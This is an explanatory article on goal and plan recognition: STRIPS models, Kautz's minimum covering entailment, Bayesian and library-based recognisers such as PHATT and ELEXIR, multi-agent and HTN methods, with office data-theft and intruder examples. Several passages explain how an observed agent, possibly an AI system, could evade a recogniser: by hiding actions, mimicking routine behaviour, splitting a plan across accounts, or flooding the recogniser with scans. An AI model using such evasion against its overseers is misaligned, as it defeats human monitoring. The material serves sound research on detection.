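# Goal and plan recognition from partial action sequences

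## What goal and plan recognition is

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of some of its actions. In plan recognition, the observer also infers how the agent means to achieve it, including the steps still to come. Both are branches of artificial intelligence research and are closely related to automated planning, the study of programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a given goal. A recogniser works in the opposite direction, from actions back to the goal.

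Work on plan recognition goes back at least to a 1978 paper by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, who wanted the observer to infer the goal and also to arrange the actions into a structure of goals and subgoals. In their conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) count at least three problems that have been called plan recognition. Activity recognition attaches labels to noisy sensor data, such as marking the passes and throw-ins in a video of a football match. Goal recognition takes a list of distinct actions and weighs competing explanations for it, as when a program guesses whether a computer user wants to search the web or start a new document. Plan recognition proper returns the whole structure, such as an intruder's goal in a computer network together with how far the intruder has come. Researchers do not always use these labels consistently.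 The 2009 paper that brought planners into the field has "plan recognition" in its title, but Mirsky and colleagues list it as goal recognition.

*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) lists uses for goal recognition including intrusion detection, computer games, help for disabled people in their homes, and robots that work beside humans. In most of these, an early answer is much more useful than a late one.

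### An office account

Suppose an account on a company's computers logs in, opens the customer table, exports it to a file and compresses the file. The account then sends the file either to the company's backup server or to an outside address. The standard vocabulary applies even to this very small example.

The *agent* is whoever or whatever acts. Here it is the account, which may be used by a clerk, a thief with a stolen password or an AI system with access to the company's files. The *observer* is the person or program that watches the agent. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment (the account is logged in, the table is open), and an *action* changes one state into another. A *goal* is a set of facts the agent is trying to make true. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which those facts are true.

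The *candidate goals* are the ones the observer considers possible. In the office, these are a copy of the customer table on the backup server and a copy at the outside address. The observer has to supply this list. If the account were instead collecting figures for a sales report, a recogniser with only these two candidates would still pick one of them or report a tie.

Each action also has a *cost*, a number that can stand for time, effort or money, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. When every action costs 1, the cost of a plan is its length, so both office plans cost 5. The lowest-cost plan for a goal is an *optimal* plan. Costs matter to recognition because the observer needs some assumption about how agents choose their actions, and a common one is that they follow low-cost plans. Under this assumption, the goal of making a backup is a good explanation for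 five steps towards the backup server but a poor one for thirty steps through the payroll records.

### Domain models and plan libraries

The observer also has to know which actions lead to which goals. One way to supply this is a *domain model*, a description of what each action requires and changes. The usual form of such a description comes from Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a note on a program for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. (The name stands for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver.) A STRIPS description of an action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the action is possible; an *add list* of facts that the action makes true; and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false. For the office it might look like this:

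| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | account logged out | account logged in | account logged out |
| Open table | account logged in | table open | nothing |
| Export | table open | plain file exists | nothing |
| Compress | plain file exists | compressed file exists | plain file exists |
| Send to backup server | compressed file exists | copy on backup server | nothing |
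| Send to outside address | compressed file exists | copy at outside address | nothing |

In the modern notation that Keren and colleagues use, a state s is the set of facts true in it. An action a is possible when all its preconditions are in s, and it produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which removes the deleted facts and then puts in the added ones. Any fact on neither list stays as it was, so nobody has to write down that exporting a table leaves the account logged in. This convention was a large part of the point of STRIPS in 1970. An earlier problem solver by Green had needed special axioms for the relations an action left alone, for example to establish that a box does not move when the robot does.

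The table above doesn't give the order of the five steps, so a planner works it out from the preconditions. The planner would also find other routes if the model contained more actions.

The older alternative is a *plan library*, a hand-written catalogue of the known ways to reach each goal. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first presented in 1999) gives a small example for a space station. An astronaut who wants more power can either generate more or use less. Using less means opening access panel 2 and then shutting off two experiment subsystems in either order. The library is therefore a tree that branches into alternatives at some points and required steps at others. A recognizer that uses a library matches the actions against its entries. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes the domain-model approach as treating a goal as more likely when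 the actions fit an optimal or nearly optimal plan for it.

A plan library for the office would hold two recipes of five steps each. It would have no entry for a thief who prints the table and carries the paper out unless the library's author had thought of that. A planner could find this route without being given it if the domain model included the printer, but would miss it otherwise. Missing plans are a particular problem in security work because, as Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, an observer cannot assume that it knows every plan an adversary might follow.

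Unlike a bare domain model, a plan library includes information about which of the many possible routes people actually take. However, Ramírez and Geffner (2016, written in 2009) showed in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* how to translate libraries into STRIPS descriptions, so a recogniser built on a planner can work from either form.

### Two meanings of "partial"

Recognisers work from records that can be partial in two different ways. A *prefix* contains every action in a plan up to some point and none after it, such as "log in, open table, export". *Sampled observations* are actions from anywhere in the plan, in the right order but with gaps. For example, "open table, send to outside address" is a sample of two actions from a plan of five.

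Much of the experimental work uses samples of a plan's actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) define an observation sequence as a subsequence of the plan that may omit actions at any position, and they state that it need not be a prefix. Their test problems come from a standard collection whose makers took complete plans and kept each action with a probability equal to the chosen percentage. At "30% observed", each action, including the last, had a 30% chance of being kept.

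The same percentage therefore means something different in each case. Only the fifth step distinguishes the two office plans. A 40% sample made in this way contains that step 40% of the time, while a 40% prefix, which consists of logging in and opening the table, never does. The difference grows with the length of the plan. If a plan has fifty actions and only the last ten differ between the goals, a 10% sample includes at least one of those ten with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A prefix includes none of them until it covers more than 80% of the plan.

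An observer can also infer earlier actions from a later one. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) use a library in which a computer intruder must scan a system and break into it before taking over its administrator rights. If the observer sees only the takeover, the scan and the break-in must have happened unseen. In the office example, an observer who sees only the file being sent to the outside address can infer the goal and, from the preconditions, the four earlier steps.

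Someone who wants to step in before the file leaves has only the prefix to work from. Their task is *online* goal recognition, which *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) defines as recognition in which the observations arrive one after another and the recogniser gives a new answer each time. This is difficult when the observations form an *ambiguous prefix*, one that fits permitted plans for at least two candidate goals, as all four opening steps in the office do. Keren and colleagues call the cost of the longest such prefix worst-case distinctiveness, and use it to measure how long an agent's goal can stay hidden in a setting.

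### Whether the agent minds the observer

Goldman and colleagues credit Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) with a distinction that the field still uses. In *keyhole recognition* the agent takes no account of being observed, while in *intended recognition* it acts so that the observer will understand. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) presents a method by which a robot in a team can choose the plan that best separates its real goal from the other candidates. An office clerk who names an export "nightly backup" similarly helps an observer recognize its purpose.

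*Adversarial recognition* is the third setting, and its definition varies. Keren and colleagues reserve the term for an agent that tries to conceal its goal. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka call the setting adversarial whenever the agent's goals oppose the observer's, and they still count an adversary who does not know or care about the observer under keyhole recognition. A thief who does not know about the company's access logs is an adversary only in their sense. The word "intended" also varies in meaning. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) applies it to any agent that is aware of the recognition, which would include a thief who knows about the logs and works around them.

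How reliable the evidence is depends on whether the actor ignores the observer, helps the observer or hides from them. In the keyhole setting, where the actor ignores the observer, the observer can learn from past records how accounts behave when they make backups and expect the same behavior tomorrow. But a thief who knows the observer's habits can copy that behavior step by step. The file name "nightly backup" is good evidence only as long as thieves do not use it too. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of plan recognition methods assume the keyhole setting.

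### What a shared step is worth

Mirsky and colleagues write the task of goal recognition as finding P(G | o), the probability of a goal G given the observations o. Bayes' rule gives it as P(o | G) × P(G) / P(o). With two candidate goals it is easier to divide one such expression by the other, because P(o) then cancels:

P(outside | o) / P(backup | o) = [P(outside) / P(backup)] × [P(o | outside) / P(o | backup)]

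In words, the odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation under one goal divided by its probability under the other. For a sequence of actions, the observer multiplies by one ratio per action, each calculated given the earlier actions.

If one such export in a thousand is bound for the outside address, the odds of outside to backup start at 1 to 999. Both plans begin with the account logging in, so that action is equally probable under both goals. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 999. The same holds when the account opens the table, exports it and compresses the file. Because the ratios multiply, any number of such steps leaves the odds unchanged, and the observer learns nothing from them about which of the two goals the account has.

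The rarity of an action does not enter the ratio, so the export does not favor theft over backup just because exporting a whole customer table is unusual and rather alarming. The ratio compares the candidate goals, and the answer can change with the list of candidates. For example, a third candidate might be looking up one customer's telephone number. If an account with that goal exports the table one time in a hundred, and an account with either of the other goals does so nearly every time, then the export multiplies the odds against the telephone lookup by almost a hundred, but still does not help distinguish the backup from the theft.

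Then the file goes to the outside address. If backups never went there, the observer could be certain of the outside goal. More realistically, suppose that someone making a backup picks that address by mistake once in a thousand times, while someone with the outside goal picks it 99 times in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, and the odds of the outside goal become 990 to 999. Even after the most incriminating action in the plan, the odds are only roughly even, and the file has already been sent. Low starting odds are typical of this kind of work. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka note that harmful explanations usually have low probabilities because harmful behaviour is rare.

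An ambiguous prefix can still be informative, because two goals may both permit an action but make it unequally probable. If accounts compressed the file in 90% of thefts and 60% of backups, compression would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would move the odds of theft from 1:999 to 1:666. This is weak evidence, but ten actions with that ratio, each ratio calculated given the earlier actions, would multiply the odds by about 58.

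The absence of an expected action can also be evidence about a goal. In a space station example from Goldman and colleagues, an astronaut opens panel 1 and starts generator B, which fits the goals of more power and more oxygen equally well. If the astronaut then does other things and the oxygen generator stays off, more power becomes the better explanation. A compressed file that sits unsent for a day would count against the backup explanation if backups are normally sent within minutes. This inference requires a complete record of actions, because a step missing from a sample may have happened unobserved.

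Whether a recogniser picks up such clues depends on the probabilities it uses. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) reports two experiments with planner-based recognisers. In one, the agent first performed 28 extra actions, including drinking beer, that no optimal plan for any candidate goal required. Drinking beer makes a visit to the bathroom more likely, but it is not a precondition of going there, so the extra actions affected the estimates for all the goals alike. The recognisers found the right goal only at the fifth action after the extra ones, shortly before the agent reached it.

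## Hunting or robbing a bank: Kautz's logical plan recognition

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published "Generalized Plan Recognition", which, according to Goldman and colleagues, framed the discussion of plan recognition from then on. Kautz and Allen defined the task as finding the smallest set of top-level actions that explains everything the observer has seen. Kautz turned this definition into a system of logic in his doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (1987), and gave a shorter account in a book chapter, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991).

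Some earlier researchers had used rules that reversed a sound inference. For example, robbing a bank involves getting a gun, so they inferred that someone getting a gun "may" be planning a bank robbery. Kautz complained that such rules generate "staggering numbers of possible plans", and that the theory didn't cover which rules to apply or when to stop. He wanted to specify exactly which conclusions the observations justify, so he had to state all the observer's assumptions as premises.

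### The event hierarchy

Kautz's version of a plan library is an *event hierarchy* with two kinds of link. An "is a" link connects a specific kind of event to a more general one, such as making spaghetti to making noodles. A "has part" link connects an event to its steps. The top of the hierarchy is a special kind of event called *End*, which covers any event that is not a step in a larger one. Recognising a plan means describing the End events that the observed actions belong to.

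His smallest example has four kinds of End event, built from three kinds of step:

| End event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | go to the woods |
| Hunt | get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a cheque | go to a bank |

Each row becomes an axiom. The one for hunting is:

∀x . Hunt(x) ⊃ GetGun(s1(x)) ∧ GoToWoods(s2(x))

In words, every hunt x has a step s1(x) in which the agent gets a gun and a step s2(x) in which the agent goes to the woods. The numbers do not indicate the order of the steps. Four more axioms state that hikes, hunts, robberies and cheque-cashings are all End events. A larger hierarchy can add constraints, for example that one step comes before another or that both involve the same file.

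### The agent gets a gun

Suppose the observer learns that some event C was an instance of getting a gun. The axioms still don't entail that anyone is hunting or robbing a bank, or even that any End event is taking place, because they let the observer infer steps from a plan but not a plan from its steps.

Kautz rejects the obvious repair, a rule that whoever gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it, for three reasons. First, for some kinds of event, nobody can state conditions sufficient to show that the event took place. Second, even where someone can, the observer would have to see every step before drawing the conclusion, and plan recognition is largely meant to predict the steps still to come. Third, the rule would be false of a person who cashes a cheque on the way to a hunting trip.

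What he adds instead is the assumption that the hierarchy is complete. Every event that is not an End event must be a step in some larger event, and the hierarchy lists all the larger events it could belong to. For the gun, this gives:

∀x . GetGun(x) ⊃ [∃y . Hunt(y) ∧ x = s1(y)] ∨ [∃y . RobBank(y) ∧ x = s1(y)]

It now follows that the agent is either hunting or robbing a bank. Getting a gun is an ambiguous prefix, so the observer cannot tell which, and can predict only that the agent will go to the woods or to a bank.

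Sometimes a disjunction like this is enough to act on. In an example from Kautz's thesis, the observer learns that a cook is making either spaghetti or fettuccine. Both are noodles, which the hierarchy lists only as ingredients of pasta dishes, and every pasta dish involves boiling water. The observer can therefore predict the boiling without knowing the dish, and can fetch a pot or, if hostile, shut off the water supply. Hunting and robbery have no remaining step in common, so the observer in the gun example can't make a similar prediction.

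The completeness assumption is strong. The recogniser would identify a person who takes a gun to be repaired as a hunter or a robber, because the hierarchy has no entry for repairs. Planner-based recognisers later built new plans by chaining preconditions and effects, but Kautz chose not to because the number of possible plans would be infinite. He did suggest an End event called Error, with one variety for each observable action, so that an action could also be explained as a mistake.

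Goldman and colleagues object to the sharp distinction between End events and mere steps. In the control rooms they studied, idle operators often glance at a reading for its own sake. Kautz also conceded that End events could be hard to define in general, and remarked that "stay alive" might be the only one.

### The agent goes to a bank

Next, the observer sees the agent go to a bank. By the completeness assumption, this is a step in cashing a cheque or in robbing the bank. The gun already implied a hunt or a robbery. Robbery appears in both disjunctions, but it does not follow from them, because the agent could be planning to hunt and, separately, to cash a cheque.

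To infer a robbery, Kautz appeals to Occam's razor and assumes as few End events as possible. One is enough in this case, so the same event must explain both the gun and the bank. He also assumes that no event belongs to two different kinds unless the hierarchy includes a kind that falls under both. This rules out an event that is both a hunt and the cashing of a cheque, and leaves robbery as the only explanation.

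Kautz's name for the general relation is *minimum covering entailment*. A covering model is a possible situation in which every event is either an End event or part of one. The minimum covering models of some observations are those with the fewest End events, and the observer may conclude whatever is true in all of them. Written as a proof, a conclusion Ω follows from observations Γ when

Γ ∪ cl(H) ∪ MAᵢ ⊢ Ω

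where cl(H) is the hierarchy together with its completeness assumptions, and MAᵢ is the assumption that there are at most i End events. The number i is the smallest that does not lead to a contradiction. If the observer happens to know that the agent is not robbing the bank, a single End event is impossible and i rises to two. It then follows that the agent is hunting and cashing a cheque.

Constraints on the steps can also force the observer to separate two plans. In another of Kautz's examples, a computer user copies the file foo to bar, copies jack to sprat, and then deletes foo. Two plans in the hierarchy include copying and deleting. A user can rename a file by copying it under a new name and deleting the original, or modify a file by making a backup copy, editing the original and deleting the backup.

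Each plan has only one copying step, so the two copies must belong to separate plans. The deletion of foo cannot go with the second copy, which involves only jack and sprat. It cannot be the last step of modifying foo either, because that step would delete the backup, bar. The user must therefore be renaming foo to bar. The user could still be either renaming or modifying jack.

### Two errands that look like one crime

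The gun and bank case has no file names to show which actions belong to separate plans. In Kautz's example, Leo needs cash, takes out his shotgun and goes to the bank. Someone sees him in the woods later that day. Before that sighting, minimum covering entailment implies a robbery. No End event in the hierarchy includes a gun, a bank and the woods, so the sighting raises the minimum number of End events to two. Robbery is now only one possibility, because Leo may have robbed the bank and then gone hunting or hiking, or he may have cashed a cheque and gone hunting.

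Kautz regarded this retreat as a defect, because most readers would go on believing in the robbery. He therefore defined an incremental version of the theory that keeps the conclusion that Leo robbed the bank, even after the sighting in the woods. He then continued the story to show that there had been no robbery. Leo had waited in a long line to cash his paycheck, and was glad to be out stalking moose at last. Kautz compared such stories to garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis before the end, and called them awkward or deliberately misleading.

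That defence is fair for understanding stories, because an author who mentions a shotgun and a bank in consecutive sentences usually means the reader to connect them. It is much weaker for keyhole recognition, the thesis's main setting. People do not arrange their errands to avoid misleading an observer, and a man who owns a shotgun will sometimes go to the bank for unrelated reasons.

Preferring fewer plans does help when a crime is spread over ordinary actions. The observer connects the steps as soon as a single plan in the hierarchy can explain them all, even if each step looks innocent alone. As with any plan library, this only works for crimes in the hierarchy.

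Long records are also difficult to handle, because when there is more than one End event, n observations can have on the order of 2ⁿ consistent groupings in the worst case. Kautz discusses reducing the work by attaching each new observation to the most recent End event that it fits. This helps greatly, but he notes that it makes the recogniser even more prone to garden-path errors. For example, if an agent began an innocent task between two steps of a harmful plan, and the second step also fit that task, the recogniser would assign the step to the innocent task.

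### The objection from probability

Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman made the best-known objection to this approach in 1993. As Goldman and colleagues summarise it, Kautz and Allen ignored how likely different plans are before the observer has seen anything. Counting only End events makes hunting and bank robbery equally good explanations of the gun. Charniak and Goldman argued that plan recognition is a search for the best explanation and is therefore best done by Bayesian inference.

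To see how much this matters, suppose that on any given day one person in a hundred goes hunting, one in ten cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank. When an observer has only seen someone get a gun, hunting is 10,000 times more likely than robbery. Once the person also goes to the bank, the observer has to compare one robbery with two errands, hunting and cashing a cheque. If the errands are independent, the probability of both is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is still a thousand times the probability of a robbery. In a town of 100,000 people, about a hundred would run both errands each day, and an observer using minimum covering entailment would take all of them for robbers, although a real robbery would happen only about once in ten days.

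Counting End events does have a probabilistic justification. If plans are independent and each has the same prior probability p, then one plan has probability p and two have p², which is smaller. Kautz makes this argument in his thesis, and Goldman and colleagues agree that Bayesian inference favours the smaller explanation when the hypotheses are equally likely. The rule fails when robbery is so rare that P(robbery) is less than P(hunt) × P(cheque).

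Kautz knew about the probabilistic alternative. He preferred logic mainly because probability theory provides a way to compare hypotheses but not to produce them. Plans have parameters, such as which file or which bank, so there can be infinitely many hypotheses to compare, whereas in his system the observer deduces the parameters. He also pointed out that someone still has to decide when a hypothesis is probable enough to accept, and a rule such as "accept anything above 0.95" doesn't help an observer who knows only which of two hypotheses is likelier.

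Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, partly addressed the first point. They separated constructing candidate plans from choosing among them, and gave a formal model of the choice. Their model has a knowledge base of general facts and a set of rules for building a Bayesian network from it. The program then evaluates the network to find the most probable plans. The second point applies to any recogniser that returns probabilities, because someone has to choose how probable a plan must be before acting on it.

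By 1991, Kautz called the use of prior probabilities a major strength of the rival approach and accepted that his own theory was "simply too weak" in some domains. He expected that quantitative measures could be added to it. In his thesis, he had suggested applying them last, to rank the interpretations that remained after the simplicity assumptions were applied. This would settle the case where only the gun has been observed and hunting and robbery are both still possible. It would not help with Leo at the bank, because by then the assumption of a single End event has already ruled out that he is both going hunting and cashing a cheque.

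The observer would have to apply the probabilities earlier, before discarding the larger explanations. Kautz's algorithm already keeps those explanations. When it merges the gun and the bank into one plan, it also stores the larger explanation, in which they are unrelated, in case a later observation requires it. It does not report that explanation while a smaller one is available.

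## Computer intruders: several plans recognised at once from a library

Kautz's system reported only the explanations with the fewest plans. That approach is poorly suited to computer security, where one intruder may have two aims and several intruders may be active on the same network. In 2001 Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman extended an earlier probabilistic method to intruders. Their recogniser, PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker), keeps every explanation that fits the observations and gives each one a probability. They published a long account of it in 2009.

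In Geib and Goldman's small example library, a data thief scans the system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains administrator rights, copies the data out and hides the traces. A vandal scans, breaks in, changes a web page and hides the traces. Someone gathering information also begins with a scan. A scan alone therefore fits all three goals, and a scan followed by a break-in still fits both theft and vandalism.

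### What made intruders difficult

Suppose the observer sees someone take over administrator rights and then change a web page. No goal in the library includes both actions, so the observer has to infer two interleaved plans. Methods borrowed from language analysis could not easily do this. Some researchers had treated a plan as a sentence and its actions as words, but Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, point out that standard parsing programs take one sentence at a time and usually expect to see all of it. People interleave tasks such as child care, laundry and cleaning the kitchen, but they don't interleave sentences. Plans whose steps can occur in different orders are also difficult, because an ordinary grammar needs a separate rule for each order.

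Intruders also hide their actions, whereas earlier recognisers had assumed a complete record of what the agent did. Geib and Goldman infer hidden actions from later steps and from visible effects. For example, an administrator can notice that the event logs are gone even if nobody observed the intruder deleting them. Some actions are harder to hide than others, so the model can include a separate probability of detection for each.

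### The actions open to the agent

PHATT is based on a model of how agents carry out plans, which Goldman and colleagues introduced in 1999. The agent first chooses a set of goals and a way to reach each one. These choices determine the *pending set*, the actions that the agent could do next. When the agent does one of these actions, that action leaves the set and any actions it makes possible join it. A thief's pending set contains only the scan at first, and only the break-in after the scan. After the break-in, it contains both taking over administrator rights and hiding traces, because in the library an intruder can hide traces at any time from then on. An intruder who wants both theft and vandalism starts with two scans pending, one for each plan.

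The recogniser works backwards through this process. It builds *explanations*, each of which assigns every observed action to a step in some plan. When a new action arrives, the program looks for every way to fit it into each existing explanation. The action may continue a plan already in the explanation, if the action is pending there, or start a new plan. The program makes a copy of the explanation for each possibility if there are several, and discards the explanation if there are none.

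The program then gives each explanation e a weight, which Geib and colleagues calculate by multiplying three things:

P(e and observations) = (prior probabilities of its goals) × (probabilities of the methods chosen) × (1 / size of the pending set, for each action)

The last part assumes the agent is equally likely to pick any pending action. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that include it, divided by the total weight of all explanations.

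As an illustration, suppose that the prior probability is 0.001 for theft, 0.002 for vandalism and 0.01 for information gathering, and that gathering information takes only a scan. If the observer sees every action, six actions could give the following results:

| Observed action | Explanations left | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 3 | 8% |
| Break in | 2 | 33% |
| Scan | 6 | 38% |
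| Change web page | 3 | 6% |
| Break in | 2 | 33% |
| Take over administrator rights | 1 | 100% |

The first scan could belong to any of the three goals, but the break-in rules out information gathering. The second scan must start another plan, because neither theft nor vandalism has two scans. That plan could serve any of the three goals, so two explanations become six. One of them is a theft together with information gathering. Its goals contribute 0.001 × 0.01 and its three actions contribute 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3. The first action counts as a choice between two because, if the agent had both goals from the start, both scans were already pending. The program therefore has to correct the earlier pending sets whenever it adds a goal.

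Only a vandal who has already broken in would change the web page, so vandalism now explains the first break-in. Theft could still be the second plan, but information gathering is a much more likely reason for the second scan, and the probability of theft falls to 6%. The second break-in rules out information gathering. The takeover leaves vandalism and theft together as the only explanation, one step before the thief copies the data.

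The goal probabilities can add up to more than 100%, because an agent may have several goals. After the second scan they are 38% for theft, 72% for vandalism and 77% for information gathering.

No other goal in the library involves administrator rights, so the final 100% depends on Kautz's assumption that the library is complete. Geib and colleagues suggest adding entries that allow any action to be a goal in its own right. The system can then explain an unfamiliar plan as a series of unrelated actions, though this explanation is less probable than a known plan.

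Hidden actions add further explanations. In one of Geib and Goldman's examples, the observer sees a break-in and later finds the logs deleted, and the intruder can have hidden at most three actions. There must have been a hidden scan before the break-in and a hidden deletion after it. There may also have been a third hidden action, which could be another scan, the takeover or the change to a web page. Nine sequences fit the two observations when the different positions for this third action are counted, and theft and vandalism are equally likely.

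A limit on hidden actions also lets the observer work out how far the intruder can have got. If the intruder can hide only two actions and the observer has seen only a break-in, at most three actions have taken place. Copying the data is the fourth step of a theft, so the intruder cannot have done it yet. If the intruder could hide three actions, the intruder might already have copied the data.

PHATT deals with intruders who hide their actions, but not with those who try to mislead the observer. The model assumes that the agent picks pending actions at random, so it cannot represent decoys. The 2001 version also assumes that every report is true, which Geib and Goldman admit is doubtful when the agent is hostile.

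### The cost of a shared opening

Keeping every explanation takes a lot of computation when many plans start the same way. If each of n observed actions could begin any of k plans, there are up to kⁿ explanations. With five plans and six scans, there are up to 5⁶, or 15,625, and each further scan multiplies that number by five. An intruder could therefore overload a recogniser that keeps every explanation by scanning repeatedly.

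*Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (Geib, 2004) analyses how the properties of a plan library affect the number of explanations any complete recogniser has to consider. According to the summary in *Search Performance of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition in a General Model* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2010), growth in that number depends mainly on repeated actions and on the number of "unordered leaders", roughly the actions that can come first in a plan. If a plan's steps can come in any order, any of them can come first.

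Geib and colleagues measured this effect in 2008 with artificial libraries of 100 goals. In each test the agent carried out one plan of nine actions, and the recogniser saw all of them. The experiment varied only the order in which the steps could occur. It compared PHATT with a newer program, Yappr (Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer). PHATT copies the whole structure of the plans each time it copies an explanation, while Yappr copies only the parts that are still unfinished, along with a list of the rules it has used. The average running times were:

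| Order of steps within each group of three | PHATT | Yappr |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 41 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| One step must come first | 19 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| One step must come last | 193 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Any order | unfinished after several minutes | 15.7 seconds |

The agent had only one goal, but both programs had to allow for several. When one step had to come last, they built up explanations with several copies of a goal and could discard them only on seeing the final action. Yappr needs less computation to copy each explanation, but it builds as many as PHATT, so it would also fail on a somewhat longer plan with unordered steps.

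A more basic remedy is to delay guessing the goal. Geib's 2009 paper *Delaying Commitment in Plan Recognition Using Combinatory Categorial Grammars* presented a recogniser called ELEXIR, which uses a type of grammar from linguistics that stores a plan's structure in the entries for individual actions. Geib's work in the European research project PACO-PLUS calls the action whose entry carries the goal the plan's "head". If the head of the theft plan is the takeover of administrator rights, the recogniser records a scan simply as a scan. It adds theft as a possible goal only when it detects a takeover, and then checks whether the earlier steps have been observed. Six scans then need only one explanation instead of 15,625.

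The warning comes later, however, because the recogniser does not include theft among its hypotheses until the head appears. Making the scan the head would give an earlier warning but would bring back all the guesses. ELEXIR's output is also less detailed. *SLIM* (2017), which presents a later library-based recogniser, describes the grammar as more compact but less expressive, since it yields probabilities for categories instead of complete plans.

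### Plans divided among several actors

An intruder can also divide a plan among several accounts, so that no single account does anything unusual. The observer then has to work out which accounts belong together as well as what they are doing. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) formally defined this problem. The record is a table with a row for each time step and a column for each agent. A team plan is a smaller table that can occur wherever its actions match those of some group of agents in the record. An explanation is a set of such occurrences that covers every action in the record exactly once. The recogniser looks for the explanation with the highest total score.

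A recogniser that must explain every agent's actions can rule out a false team. Banerjee and Kraemer (2011), in *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, give an example with four robot arms that stack lettered blocks. Arms 1 and 2 appear to spell TAR, and arms 3 and 4 appear to spell AXE, but the actions of arms 2 and 3 also fit TAX. If arms 2 and 3 were a team, no plan in the library would explain the actions of arms 1 and 4, so the recogniser rejects TAX. On a company network, this reasoning would work only if the library covered ordinary work as well as attacks.

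Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle proved that many agents make the problem harder in principle. For a single agent, if the library lists every permitted sequence of actions separately, the running time is polynomial in the length of the record and the size of the library. Such a library can be enormous, since nine steps in any order make 362,880 sequences. With an unlimited number of agents, the problem is NP-complete even with a fully written-out library and teams of just three members, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, exact cover, into plan recognition. Exact cover is the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection together contain every element exactly once. Each element becomes an agent and each set becomes a team plan.

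Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer later showed in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2015) that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, even with a more compact type of library. If the number of agents can grow, it is NP-complete even when the record covers a single time step. An observer who watches three known accounts therefore has a much easier problem than one who must find the conspirators among all of a company's accounts.

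Banerjee and Kraemer's 2011 experiments show how much interleaving increases the number of possible plan occurrences in a record. They simulated teams of intruders over 15 time steps, with five goals and plans of about 16 steps. When 14 agents finished or abandoned one plan before starting another, there were about 500 possible occurrences. When the agents could interleave their plans, there were about five million, and a program that listed them all first exceeded its twelve-hour limit in 70% of the tests. A new program that generated occurrences only as needed produced about 300 and finished every time, but with 40 agents it ran out of time in 57% of the tests. The conditions were favourable, because the record had no missing or mistaken actions and the library was complete.

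The scoring in these experiments also penalised slow plans. When interleaving was possible, each extra time step between a plan's first and last observed actions divided its likelihood by e, or about 2.7. Spreading the same actions over ten more steps therefore made the plan about 22,000 times less likely. This rule helps prevent the recogniser from joining unrelated actions, but it would also make a patient intruder's plan harder to recognise.

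### Recognition with a hierarchical planner

A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) combines a plan library with a domain model. It has methods for breaking a large task, such as making soup, into smaller ones, and its basic actions have preconditions and effects as in STRIPS.

In *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (2018), Höller, Behnke and colleagues showed how to use an unmodified HTN planner as a recogniser. They add a new top-level task that the planner can turn into any of the candidate goals. A candidate can combine several tasks, such as making pasta and making sauce, and the planner may interleave their steps. To make the plan begin with the observed actions, they add copies of those actions and a series of markers to the domain model. The copy of the third observed action, for example, requires marker 2, deletes it and adds marker 3. Every other action requires the final marker,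 so it cannot occur until the observed actions are finished. If the observer may have missed some actions, they drop this requirement so that other actions can fill the gaps.

A single run of the planner then returns both a goal and a plan. However, the planner gives no probabilities, and the observer still has to list every combination of goals to consider.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, April 2026) added probabilities. Its model of the agent resembles PHATT's. The agent chooses methods to break the goal down, then repeatedly picks at random from the actions currently possible, and the observer does not know how much of the plan has been completed. An exact calculation would require summing over all possible plans, so the recogniser instead divides the probability of one plan that includes the observations by the probability of one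 made without regard to them. A goal scores well if the agent did not have to depart from its usual plan to produce the observed actions.

They tested the method on a kitchen problem with more than 1,000 possible meals, many with the same opening steps. The recogniser saw a true prefix of each plan and ranked up to five candidates. The table shows how often it found the right meal:

| Share of plan seen | Höller and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, first choice | Zhang and colleagues, top three |
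|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

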